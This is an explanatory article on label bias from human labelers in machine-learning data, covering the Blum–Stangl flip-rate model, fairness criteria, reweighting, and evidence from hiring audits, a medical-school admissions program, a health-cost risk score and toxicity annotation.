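# Label bias from human labelers and reweighting as a remedy

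## What label bias is and what it means to reweight data

Label bias is systematic error in training labels that differs between demographic groups. Training fits a machine-learning model to its labels, so if labelers judged one group too harshly, the model's predictions for that group tend to be too harsh as well. Reweighting, one family of remedies, leaves the labels unchanged and adjusts how much each example counts in training.

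A company that receives more job applications than its staff can read might train a model to screen them. The model learns from thousands of old résumés, each labeled with a manager's decision to interview or reject the applicant. Suppose the managers rejected some qualified applicants because they belonged to a particular group. The labels then contain errors that consistently disfavor that group, and nothing in the files identifies them. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes nearly the same situation, in which an automated résumé scorer learns from the past scores of a biased hiring manager or committee.

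The *Introduction* to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* gives an example in which the label is an employee's average performance rating after two years, and one group's ratings are lower. The managers may have discriminated, but the workplace may also have been unwelcoming, earlier schooling may have been unequal, or the groups may really differ. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which of these explains the gap, so any correction depends on an assumption about how much of it is error.

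Such cases raise the questions of how the managers' errors get into the trained model and whether reweighting the data can correct for them when nobody knows which judgments were wrong.

### From résumés to a trained classifier

The features are the facts about an applicant that the model receives, such as degrees and years of experience. The label is the verdict, with 1 (positive) for "interview" and 0 (negative) for "reject". A classifier is a rule that predicts the label from the features. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

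Training searches a family of possible rules for the one with the lowest average loss on the examples at hand. For n examples with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it looks for the rule f that minimizes

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where ℓ is the loss. The technical name is empirical risk minimization. As Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, the average over the sample stands in for the average over the whole population, and a learner's usual worry is the gap between the two. A larger sample normally narrows that gap. It does not help with label bias, because more verdicts from the same managers only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

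Even a perfect learner with perfect labels makes mistakes. Suppose ten applicants have identical features and six of them are qualified. No rule based on those features can tell the applicants apart, so the best one accepts all ten and is wrong about four. *Classification*, another chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, states that if both kinds of error are equally bad, the rule with the fewest errors predicts positive when the probability of a positive label, given the features, exceeds one half. This rule, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, is a theoretical benchmark because nobody knows those probabilities exactly.

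The true label is the outcome that a fair and accurate labeler would record, and the observed label is the one that somebody did record. A classifier's measured accuracy depends on which of the two it is tested against. In Blum and Stangl's setup, the learner must recover the Bayes-optimal classifier for the true labels from data that contain only observed ones. They measure success by accuracy on the true labels, so even an employer with no interest in fairness has a reason to care about the correction.

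### Label bias and three things it resembles

In Blum and Stangl's model of label bias, everyone in the advantaged group, Group A, is labeled correctly. In the disadvantaged group, Group B, unqualified members are also labeled correctly, but each qualified member is independently mislabeled as negative with probability ν, the flip rate. If 300 people from Group B apply, 150 of them qualified, and ν is one third, the data will show about 100 positives and 200 negatives. About 50 of those negatives are wrong, so the group's base rate, the share of its members whose label is positive, appears to be about 33% when it is really 50%.

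*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that four probabilities fully describe this kind of error for a yes-or-no label: the chances of a downward flip and an upward flip in each group. Blum and Stangl set three of the four to zero. Managers who approve unqualified members of Group A would also introduce label bias, by making a different one of the four positive.

Labeling error is random when the two groups have the same flip probabilities, as when a clerk types one verdict in twenty wrongly, whoever the applicant is. Such errors, equally likely in both directions, have little effect on the best rule. If 60% of applicants are qualified, the clerk's errors leave 59% with a positive label, still a majority. If instead one third of qualified applicants are labeled negative and there are no errors in the other direction, only 40% have a positive label, which is no longer a majority. Parikh, Frank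 and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, define label bias as error whose frequency or direction depends on the group or the annotation process. They cite earlier evidence that models which tolerate random noise are sensitive to even modest label bias. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) found extensive research on label noise but relatively little explicitly on label bias.

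With selection bias, examples are missing at rates that depend on group and label, but the remaining labels are correct. The archive might lack the files of qualified Group B applicants who took jobs elsewhere before a manager judged them. If a third of the 150 qualified applicants are missing, the company sees 100 positives and 150 negatives, all correctly labeled. Blum and Stangl call this under-representation bias. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) suggest the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a real example. The tax administration used a model to choose which recipients to audit, and the training data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same offense. Fraud by foreigners would then have been over-represented in the data.

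Some authors use "underrepresentation" more loosely, to mean that a group is scarce in the data, whatever its labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed members of the disadvantaged group regardless of their labels and, separately, flipped some of the group's positive labels. They concluded that scarcity does less harm than researchers usually assume, and that label bias could be far more damaging than scarcity, especially when combined with features that reveal group membership.

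A proxy label accurately records something other than the quantity of interest, such as a patient's health costs instead of their health needs. Proxies are common because the quantity of interest is often impossible to observe. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan et al., 2023) gives disease status, the toxicity of an online comment and future job performance as examples. Human decision-makers reason about these quantities, while models predict whatever proxy the dataset contains.

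Many authors count proxy labels as label bias. Favier and colleagues do so for health cost as a stand-in for health need, and Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), do so for rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. A recent legal article, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), does the same for COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. This wider usage is reasonable because, if hospitals spend less on one group's patients for the same illness, cost understates that group's need, much as a harsh human labeler would.

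However, the error in a proxy can depend on a feature, such as address, as well as on the group. A person in a heavily policed neighborhood is more likely to be arrested for the same conduct. The legal article quotes the point that a model of arrests may therefore predict crime better if it leaves out the neighborhood. In Blum and Stangl's account of the biased manager, by contrast, a label flip depends only on the applicant's group and true label. Favier and colleagues build the same restriction into their formal definition of label bias and admit that it is a simplification.

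### Three fairness criteria

Most corrections for label bias depend on a definition of an unbiased classifier. Three definitions matter here. The oldest, demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the other two. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups, where the true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier predicts to be positive. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier predicts to be positive.

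The table shows how an invented screening model treats 150 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 3 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 50 of 100 = 50% | 19 of 50 = 38% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 3 of 30 = 10% |

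The model satisfies equal opportunity, since a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection in either group. It fails equalized odds, because an unqualified applicant from Group A is twice as likely to be selected as one from Group B. It would satisfy equalized odds if it selected six unqualified people from Group B instead of three. It would still fail demographic parity, selecting 50% of Group A and 44% of Group B, because the base rates differ (50% and 40%). If the base rates were equal, a model that satisfied equalized odds would also satisfy demographic parity.

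Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. First, the company could satisfy it by choosing carefully from Group A and then selecting any 25 people from Group B, qualified or not. Second, with base rates like those in the table, demographic parity rules out a perfectly accurate classifier, while the other two criteria always allow one.

The rows of the table use true labels, which the company does not have. Demographic parity needs only group membership and predictions, so label bias cannot distort the check itself. The other two criteria need labels, and a company that uses its managers' verdicts as labels measures error relative to those verdicts, not to the true labels. The textbook's chapter on *Classification* warns that equal error rates do no good if the target is inadequate. Blum and Stangl test every criterion on the biased data because a learner has no other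 data. Whether a criterion still works when tested this way depends on the kind of bias.

### What an example weight does

An ordinary average counts every example once. Reweighting gives example i a weight wᵢ and has training minimize

w₁ × ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + w₂ × ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + wₙ × ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ).

A weight of 2 has the same effect on this sum as a second copy of the example, and a weight of 0.5 halves the example's contribution. The *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, explains weights in the same way. It adds that for many methods only the proportions matter, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

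The ten identical résumés from the earlier example now all come from Group B. Six applicants were qualified, but the managers wrongly rejected two of them, so the archive contains four positive labels and six negative ones. A classifier that minimizes error on the archive predicts a negative label for all ten. If each positive label gets a weight of 2, the positives outweigh the negatives eight to six, and the classifier predicts a positive label for all ten instead. Reweighting changes the prediction without anyone having to identify the two wrong rejections, which stay in the data as negatives with the same weight as the four correct ones.

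The size of the weight matters. Suppose another ten identical résumés from the group come from three qualified applicants and seven unqualified ones, and the managers wrongly rejected one of the qualified applicants. The archive then contains two positives and eight negatives. Weighting the positives by 2 makes the totals four to eight, so the answer correctly stays no. Weighting them by 5 makes the totals ten to eight, which wrongly changes the answer to yes. The answer in these cases depends on the odds multiplier, which is the weight on a group's positives divided by the weight on its negatives. Some methods compute it from counts of each group and label, and others adjust it over repeated rounds of training.

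An alternative to reweighting is to change the doubtful labels. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) gives a legal reason for preferring weights, because a court might regard a model trained on altered labels or features as trained on falsified data. Weights also work with most existing training software, although in practice a weight is not always equivalent to a set of copies. According to scikit-learn, some of its methods do not yet implement this equivalence correctly as of version 1.8, and for methods with a random element it holds only on average. Very large weights can also cause problems. Many programs train a model in small steps and apply a weight by multiplying the step, and *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2023) describes how a very large weight can make one step move the model much further than the example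 warrants.

Weights are well suited to correcting for missing data. If a third of Group B's qualified applicants are missing from the archive, a weight of 1.5 on the remaining 100 makes them count as the original 150 and restores the balance with the 150 negatives. The same weight does less for the biased managers' archive. The 100 recorded positives again count as 150, but the archive has 200 negatives, and 50 of those are qualified people whose résumés still train the classifier to reject similar applicants.

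## Biased labels observed in hiring, admissions, health care and text annotation

Researchers cannot tell from past decisions alone which ones were wrong, so they need other information to measure label bias. Some have sent employers applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. Others have compared a recorded label with a better measure of the same thing, or told annotators more about a text and checked whether their labels changed. To show that a model inherits bias from its labels, researchers must also examine a model trained on them.

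### Employers' responses to equivalent résumés

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Most ads received two stronger and two weaker résumés. The researchers gave one résumé in each pair, chosen at random, a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. They took the names from birth records and dropped any that people in a street survey did not associate with the expected race. Because of the random assignment, the two sets of résumés were equally good on average, so only the names can explain a difference in how employers responded.

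Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. An applicant with an African-American name would have needed about eight more years of experience to make up the difference. The bias appears in the totals but not in every employer's choices. 83% of the ads led to no callbacks, while 8.4% of employers favored the applicants with White names and 3.5% favored those with African-American names.

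These figures allow a rough estimate of the flip rate. If employers judged the White-named résumés correctly and called back no undeserving applicant with an African-American name, then about 9.65% of the African-American-named résumés deserved a callback and only 6.45% got one. Under these assumptions, employers turned away about a third of the deserving applicants with African-American names (1 − 6.45/9.65 ≈ 0.33).

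The same calculation gives 27% for the weaker résumés and 38% for the stronger ones. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names. Chance could explain the difference between 27% and 38% in samples of this size, although Bertrand and Mullainathan saw a similar pattern when they ranked the résumés a second way. If the difference is real, the flip rate depends on an applicant's qualifications, whereas Blum and Stangl's model uses a single flip rate for all qualified members of Group B.

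Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they could not observe job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that many African Americans do not have a distinctive name. The experiment is also evidence only about labelers, since nobody trained a model on the callbacks.

Kline and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment of the same kind, sending 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. They found that about 7% of the positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). If bias is that concentrated, a flip rate estimated from many employers' pooled records would be too high for most of them and too low for a few.

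### Programs fitted to past selections

A program used at St George's Hospital Medical School in London is an early and unusually well-documented case of software reproducing biased decisions. In the 1970s the school's staff rejected about three quarters of applicants on the written application alone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, studied how the assessors made these choices and wrote a program to imitate them. In 1979 the program and the assessors graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

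The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), estimated that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or origin. It stressed that the program only reflected existing bias and had not introduced any.

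Franglen adjusted the program until it matched the panel, doing by hand what training does when it minimizes error on observed labels. The high rate of agreement reassured the school's administrators, but it could not have revealed the bias. A program that assessed the sixty applicants, 3% of the 2,000, on their merits would have matched the panel less often and done worse on the school's test. A comparison with other schools would not have revealed the bias either, because Lowry and Macpherson note that 12% of the students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School.

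The penalties were explicit in the program, so its inherited bias is easy to establish. The school offered places to three people it had previously rejected, but nobody determined which of the other rejected applicants would have earned an interview from a fair panel, so the true labels remain unknown.

Current hiring tools can learn from an employer's existing staff, a less direct signal than an assessor's verdict. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. A positive label therefore depended on whom the employer had hired, kept and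 chosen as an example, and nobody had judged the people with negative labels.

The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The overall ratio passes that test, but the guidelines apply to each job separately. Although pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model, the researchers found that 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications.

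Biased hiring in the past could produce this pattern, but so could the games themselves or the choice of negative examples. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether game results predict performance at work. They found unequal recommendations from models trained on a known kind of label, but did not show how much of the inequality comes from label errors.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

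In health care, researchers have checked a label against a better measure of what it stands for. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial risk score that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Health systems apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The score predicts health costs from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile.

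The researchers linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score.

Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending on equally sick Black patients to unequal access to care. Even a perfect forecast of cost would tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

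The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate the effect on admission to the program. According to *Research Insights*, from the health policy foundation NIHCM, they replaced patients above the threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to replace the label. The new label combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions and reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. NIHCM reports that the researchers compared models by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score.

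An improvement this large is good evidence that the choice of label caused much of the disparity. But part of the improvement follows from the design, because the new label included the quantity that the researchers used to measure bias. The number of chronic conditions is also imperfect as a true label, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record, and people with less access to care may have more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded one. Laboratory results pointed in the same direction, with an average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, of 6.4% for Black patients and 5.9% for White patients.

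Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the label instead of reweighting the examples, so their success does not show that weights could have repaired the original cost data. Replacing the label required a second measure of health for every patient. Researchers developed reweighting for situations where no better label is available, such as when an employer has only the managers' verdicts.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

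Online platforms use classifiers to find offensive posts, and developers often train them on examples labeled by paid annotators. Many African Americans write in African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders consider offensive have other meanings. An annotator who does not know the dialect may label a harmless tweet as toxic. If "toxic" is the positive label, these errors flip the disadvantaged group's labels from negative to positive, the opposite of the hiring example, but making "acceptable" the positive label gives the errors the same direction as in hiring.

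Sap and colleagues (2019), as summarized in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from a self-identified African American. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem lies in the labeling rather than the text.

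Information about the group had the opposite effect in the résumé experiment, where employers treated applicants worse if their names suggested they were Black. Hiding group membership from labelers might therefore reduce label bias in hiring but increase it in text annotation. The dialect experiment does not establish the true labels, though, since annotators who know the dialect could also be too lenient. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, cautions that giving annotators such information is tricky.

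In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested whether classifiers inherit bias from their training labels, using five annotated Twitter datasets. They compared predictions for tweets that a language model had sorted by wording into "black-aligned" and "white-aligned" groups, and found substantial bias against black-aligned tweets with all five datasets. Even a classifier trained on expert labels flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist at almost twice the rate of white-aligned ones.

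Differences in vocabulary might explain such gaps, so the researchers also compared tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a common insult for women, one classifier was 2.7 times more likely to predict hate speech if the tweet was black-aligned. Among tweets with a word derived from a racial slur, it was slightly less likely to predict hate speech for black-aligned tweets. The classifiers treated the groups differently, but the tweets had no true labels, so the researchers could not tell from these comparisons how much of each gap was error.

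Later work examined the annotators. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) states that people who do not speak the dialect are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where developers hire workers for small online tasks. A majority vote among annotators removes many individual mistakes but does not remove mistakes that most of them share.

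Biased labels can also hide the harm they cause, as *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* shows with 1,471 tweets. About ten of 170 crowd workers had labeled each tweet. To create a worst case, the researchers kept only one label per tweet, from the worker with the largest gap in accuracy between the dialects. They trained a classifier on more and more of these labels and tested it against both the biased labels and an earlier set from annotators who were told to consider each tweet's context.

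The classifier was at first more accurate on African American English than on other tweets when measured against the biased labels, and the gap shrank toward zero as the training data grew. When measured against the earlier labels, it was less accurate on African American English, and the gap widened with more data. A developer with only the biased labels would have concluded that more data was making the model fairer, and would have misidentified the disadvantaged group. The earlier labels may also be wrong, since they too are crowd judgments, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* lists their source dataset among those that produced models biased against Black-oriented tweets.

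*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to reduce racial bias in these classifiers. The method penalizes a classifier if a second model can detect the text's dialect from the classifier's internal representation. False positives on African American English fell substantially, with little loss of performance at detecting hate speech. Because the method limits the information a classifier uses and does not change how much each example counts, it provides no direct evidence about reweighting.

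### Labels produced by machines

Measuring devices can introduce label bias without any human judgment. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* cites a finding that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, missed low oxygen levels roughly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model trained to predict oxygen levels using these readings as labels would learn from those errors. The readings are also wrong for some White patients, which violates the assumption that Group A's labels are all correct.

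Software that scores text can also produce biased labels. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) applied a widely used toxicity-scoring service to tweets by prominent American drag queens. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that the service rated a substantial share of the performers' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. If a developer used such scores to label training data for a new classifier, the labels would contain the same errors.

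The same risk arises when a developer asks a language model to label text, since the model learned from human writing and often from human ratings. Checking its labels against those of human annotators would detect many random mistakes but could miss a bias that the model and the annotators share. The test at St George's had this weakness because it judged the program's accuracy by comparing it with the panel whose bias it reproduced.

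## How biased labels change what a classifier learns

As labelers wrongly reject more of a group's qualified members, a classifier trained on their labels can stay the same at first and then change abruptly. In the model of label bias that Blum and Stangl use, labelers can reject 40% of a group's qualified members without changing any of a well-trained classifier's decisions, but at 45% the classifier may reject the whole group.

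### The labeling model

Blum and Stangl generate each training example in three steps. They first draw a person, who belongs to Group B with probability r and otherwise to Group A. They then assign a true label. Each group has a best rule, which accepts or rejects people based on their features, and the true label matches that rule's decision with probability 1 − η. Finally, they simulate label bias by changing each positive label in Group B to negative with probability ν, the flip rate.

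The irreducible error η, which is below one half, is the share of people whom even the best rule misclassifies. An unqualified applicant with an excellent résumé adds to η but still has a correct label, since errors in the labels come only from ν.

The best rules for the two groups accept the same share of each group and have the same η, so the groups have equal base rates. The rules themselves may differ. Blum and Stangl explain that if Group A's rule also worked for Group B, an employer could train on Group A's labels and ignore Group B's biased ones.

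### From true to observed probabilities

A member of Group B receives a positive label only if the person is truly positive and the labelers do not flip the label. For Group B members with any given features, therefore,

observed probability = (1 − ν) × true probability.

Favier and colleagues prove a more general version. If flips depend only on a person's group and true label, the observed probability within each group is a linear function of the true one. When labelers flip positives with probability d and negatives with probability u,

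observed probability = u + (1 − d − u) × true probability.

Setting u to zero and d to ν gives Blum and Stangl's case. Favier and colleagues illustrate the relation with an invented dataset:

| Highest degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 = 0% | 0 of 20 = 0% |
| Master's | 24 of 32 = 75% | 4 of 8 = 50% |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 = 100% | 6 of 9 = 67% |

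The women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every level. If the men's labels are correct and a degree is equally good evidence for both sexes, a flip rate of one third explains the whole table.

Multiplying every probability by the same positive number does not change their order. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that the general formula also preserves order within a group as long as d and u add up to less than one. Given enough data, an employer who interviews the twenty highest-scoring applicants from Group B would therefore choose the same twenty whether the classifier was trained on biased labels or true ones.

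The label bias puts Group B at a disadvantage when the employer compares the group's scores with a fixed cutoff or with Group A's scores. At a flip rate of one third, an applicant from Group B with a true probability of 0.6 has an observed probability of 0.4 and ranks below an applicant from Group A with a true probability of 0.5. A classifier that minimizes error accepts people whose observed probability exceeds one half, so a member of Group B needs a true probability above 1/(2(1 − ν)), where ν is the flip rate. This threshold is 0.625 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 0.75 at one third, and at a flip rate of 0.5 nobody in the group can qualify.

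### Why the failure is sudden

Blum and Stangl's model has only two true probabilities. It is 1 − η for everyone the best rule accepts and η for everyone it rejects. In Group B, label bias lowers these to (1 − η)(1 − ν) and η(1 − ν). The second was already below one half, so the classifier still rejects the people it should reject. The first drops below one half when ν exceeds

(1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η)).

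Once label bias exceeds this collapse threshold, the error-minimizing classifier rejects everyone in Group B. The threshold falls as the features become less informative, from 0.5 when η is 0 to about 0.44 when η is 0.1 and about 0.29 when η is 0.3.

Suppose the best rule accepts 1,000 people from Group B and η is 0.1, so 900 of them are qualified. At a flip rate of 0.44, the labelers wrongly reject 396 of the qualified people, which leaves 504 positive labels and 496 negative ones, and the classifier accepts all 1,000. At 0.45, they wrongly reject nine more, so the negative labels outnumber the positive ones by 505 to 495 and the classifier rejects all 1,000. Its accuracy on these people's true labels falls from 90% to 10%.

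An employer who tests the classifier on the managers' labels would see a less dramatic change. Accuracy on the same 1,000 people falls gradually to about 50% at the threshold, then rises again because a classifier that rejects everyone matches more of the labels as they get harsher. At a flip rate of 0.8, accuracy reaches 82%. Favier and colleagues point out the same fall and recovery in earlier simulations by Wick and colleagues, and explain it the same way.

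The collapse is abrupt because everyone the best rule accepts has the same true probability. Sharma and Deshpande relax this assumption by letting the irreducible error vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half. In their model, the classifier rejects borderline candidates first and the most clearly qualified last as the flip rate rises. Real applicants vary in this way, so a gradual loss is more realistic, though it can begin at a much lower flip rate.

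Small biases can also accumulate. Sharma and Deshpande consider data that pass through several biased stages, such as a series of reviewers who each screen the remaining applicants. If each stage flips 10% of the remaining positive labels in Group B, the combined flip rate is 41% after five stages and 47% after six. When η is 0.1, the combined rate crosses the threshold at the sixth stage.

### Errors that do less damage

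Random errors, such as a clerk's typing mistakes, affect both labels and both groups with the same probability e. The general formula then becomes

observed probability − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (true probability − ½).

As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the observed probability is on the same side of one half as the true one, so the best decision does not change. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that suitable neural networks trained on such labels approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. But the flips make a majority harder to detect in a small sample. When e is 0.4, for example, a true majority of 60% shrinks to 52% in the observed labels.

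Unequal flip rates do more harm than equal ones. Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Gábor Lugosi that relates the extra error to the gap between the two rates. When flips go in only one direction and the flip rate ν is below one half, the result implies that the error can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2ν), which is about 1.7 when ν is 0.2 and 5 when ν is 0.4. The worst case is Blum and Stangl's collapse, in which the error among the people whom the best rule accepts rises ninefold with η at 0.1.

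Image classifiers behave similarly. Priebe and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures into ten classes after corrupting the labels. Accuracy declined slowly until about 90% of the labels were wrong when the errors were spread evenly over the other nine classes, but only until 50% were wrong when each error moved a label to the next class. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) likewise finds that the tipping point depends on how many classes the errors are spread over.

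The direction of labeling errors matters more to the best decision than whether their rate differs between groups. If labelers make more mistakes on Group B's files, the best decisions stay the same as long as the mistakes are equally likely in both directions and their rate is below one half. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) uses label flips of this kind, at rates from 0 to 45%, and shows that they can mislead a fairness check. The best classifier appears to have different error rates in the two groups and so fails equalized odds.

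Missing positives are also less harmful than flipped ones. If η is 0, everyone Group B's best rule accepts is truly positive. Removing some of these people from the data leaves fewer examples, but those that remain are still labeled positive. Blum and Stangl note that a learner with enough data still finds the best rule. At the same η, flipping more than half of the group's positive labels to negative makes the classifier reject the whole group.

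When η is above 0, missing positives can also cause a collapse, but it takes many more of them than flipped positives. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 are true negatives, so the positives lose their majority only when fewer than 100 of the original 900 remain. The employer would have to lose about 89% of the positives, compared with flipping 44% of them. Flipping has a larger effect because it adds a negative label as well as removing a positive one. The two problems can occur together, which makes the bias harder to correct.

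### Removing group membership from the features

An obvious remedy is to train the classifier without telling it who belongs to which group. Suppose that 20% of the people with certain features belong to Group B, that the true probability is 0.52 for both groups, and that the flip rate is 0.5. The best decision is to accept everyone. A classifier that knows the group sees an observed probability of 0.52 for Group A and 0.26 for Group B, so it accepts the first and rejects the second. Without the group, it sees the average:

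0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.468.

This is below one half, so the classifier rejects everyone. It now treats the groups equally, but it has extended the error to Group A, whose labels were all correct, and has not helped Group B.

More generally, if the groups have equal true probabilities and a share b of the people with given features belong to Group B, removing the attribute changes the flip rate from ν to bν. In the example, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and a person needs a true probability of about 0.56 to be accepted. If the true probability had been 0.6, the pooled figure would have been 0.54 and the classifier would have accepted everyone, including the members of Group B, whom a classifier that could use group membership would have rejected. Removing the attribute can therefore help when few people with the same features belong to Group B.

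Removing group membership from the classifier's inputs does much less when the other features reveal the group. A résumé may list a women's college or a neighborhood where most residents belong to one ethnic group. If 90% of the people with certain features belong to Group B, the flip rate falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, and the classifier accepts only people whose true probability is above about 0.91. The few members of Group A with those features face the same requirement.

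Ceccon and colleagues observed both patterns in models that had no access to the group attribute. In census data with income above $50,000 as the positive label, the other features distinguished women from men very well. Flipping 20% of women's positive labels in the training data lowered the true positive rate for women from 53% to 40% and left the rate for men at 61%. In data on criminal defendants, with not reoffending as the positive label, the other features predicted race less accurately. The same intervention lowered the true positive rate from 68% to 55% for Black defendants and from 85% to 76% for white defendants.

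The gap between groups can be a poor measure of this damage. When the researchers flipped all of the Black defendants' positive labels, the gap in true positive rates was 15 percentage points, close to the original 17, but the rates had fallen to 7% and 22%. Ceccon and colleagues also found that removing the features most closely related to the group reduced the effect of flips on the gap, but some of that reduction could come from harm to the advantaged group.

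Favier and colleagues consider it reasonable to remove the attribute if people with the same features have the same true probability in both groups. In Blum and Stangl's model, the groups may need different rules, which a classifier cannot apply if it cannot distinguish the groups. An employer that discards group membership altogether also cannot check any of the fairness criteria.

### What the model leaves out

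The model's most important simplification is that every qualified member of Group B faces the same flip rate. Rough estimates from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment put the rate at 38% for stronger applicants and 27% for weaker ones. If these are right, a stronger applicant with a true probability of 0.8 has an observed probability of about 0.50, while a weaker one with a true probability of 0.7 has about 0.51. Ranking by observed probability puts the weaker applicant first, so no single cutoff for Group B can accept the stronger applicant and reject the weaker one.

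Flip rates could also vary between employers. A classifier that has the employer as an input could learn to reject Group B at employers where the bias is severe, even when the average flip rate is well below the collapse threshold.

*GFLC* (2025), which proposes a label-correction method, distinguishes errors that depend only on the true label from errors that also depend on a person's features. Dependence on features is not harmful in itself. For example, some files may be hard to judge and produce mistakes in both directions. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that if flips depend on the features but not on the true label, a method that learns the best rule for the noisy labels also learns the best rule for the true ones. When flips depend on both, the paper shows that the noisy labels preserve the ranking of people only under certain conditions.

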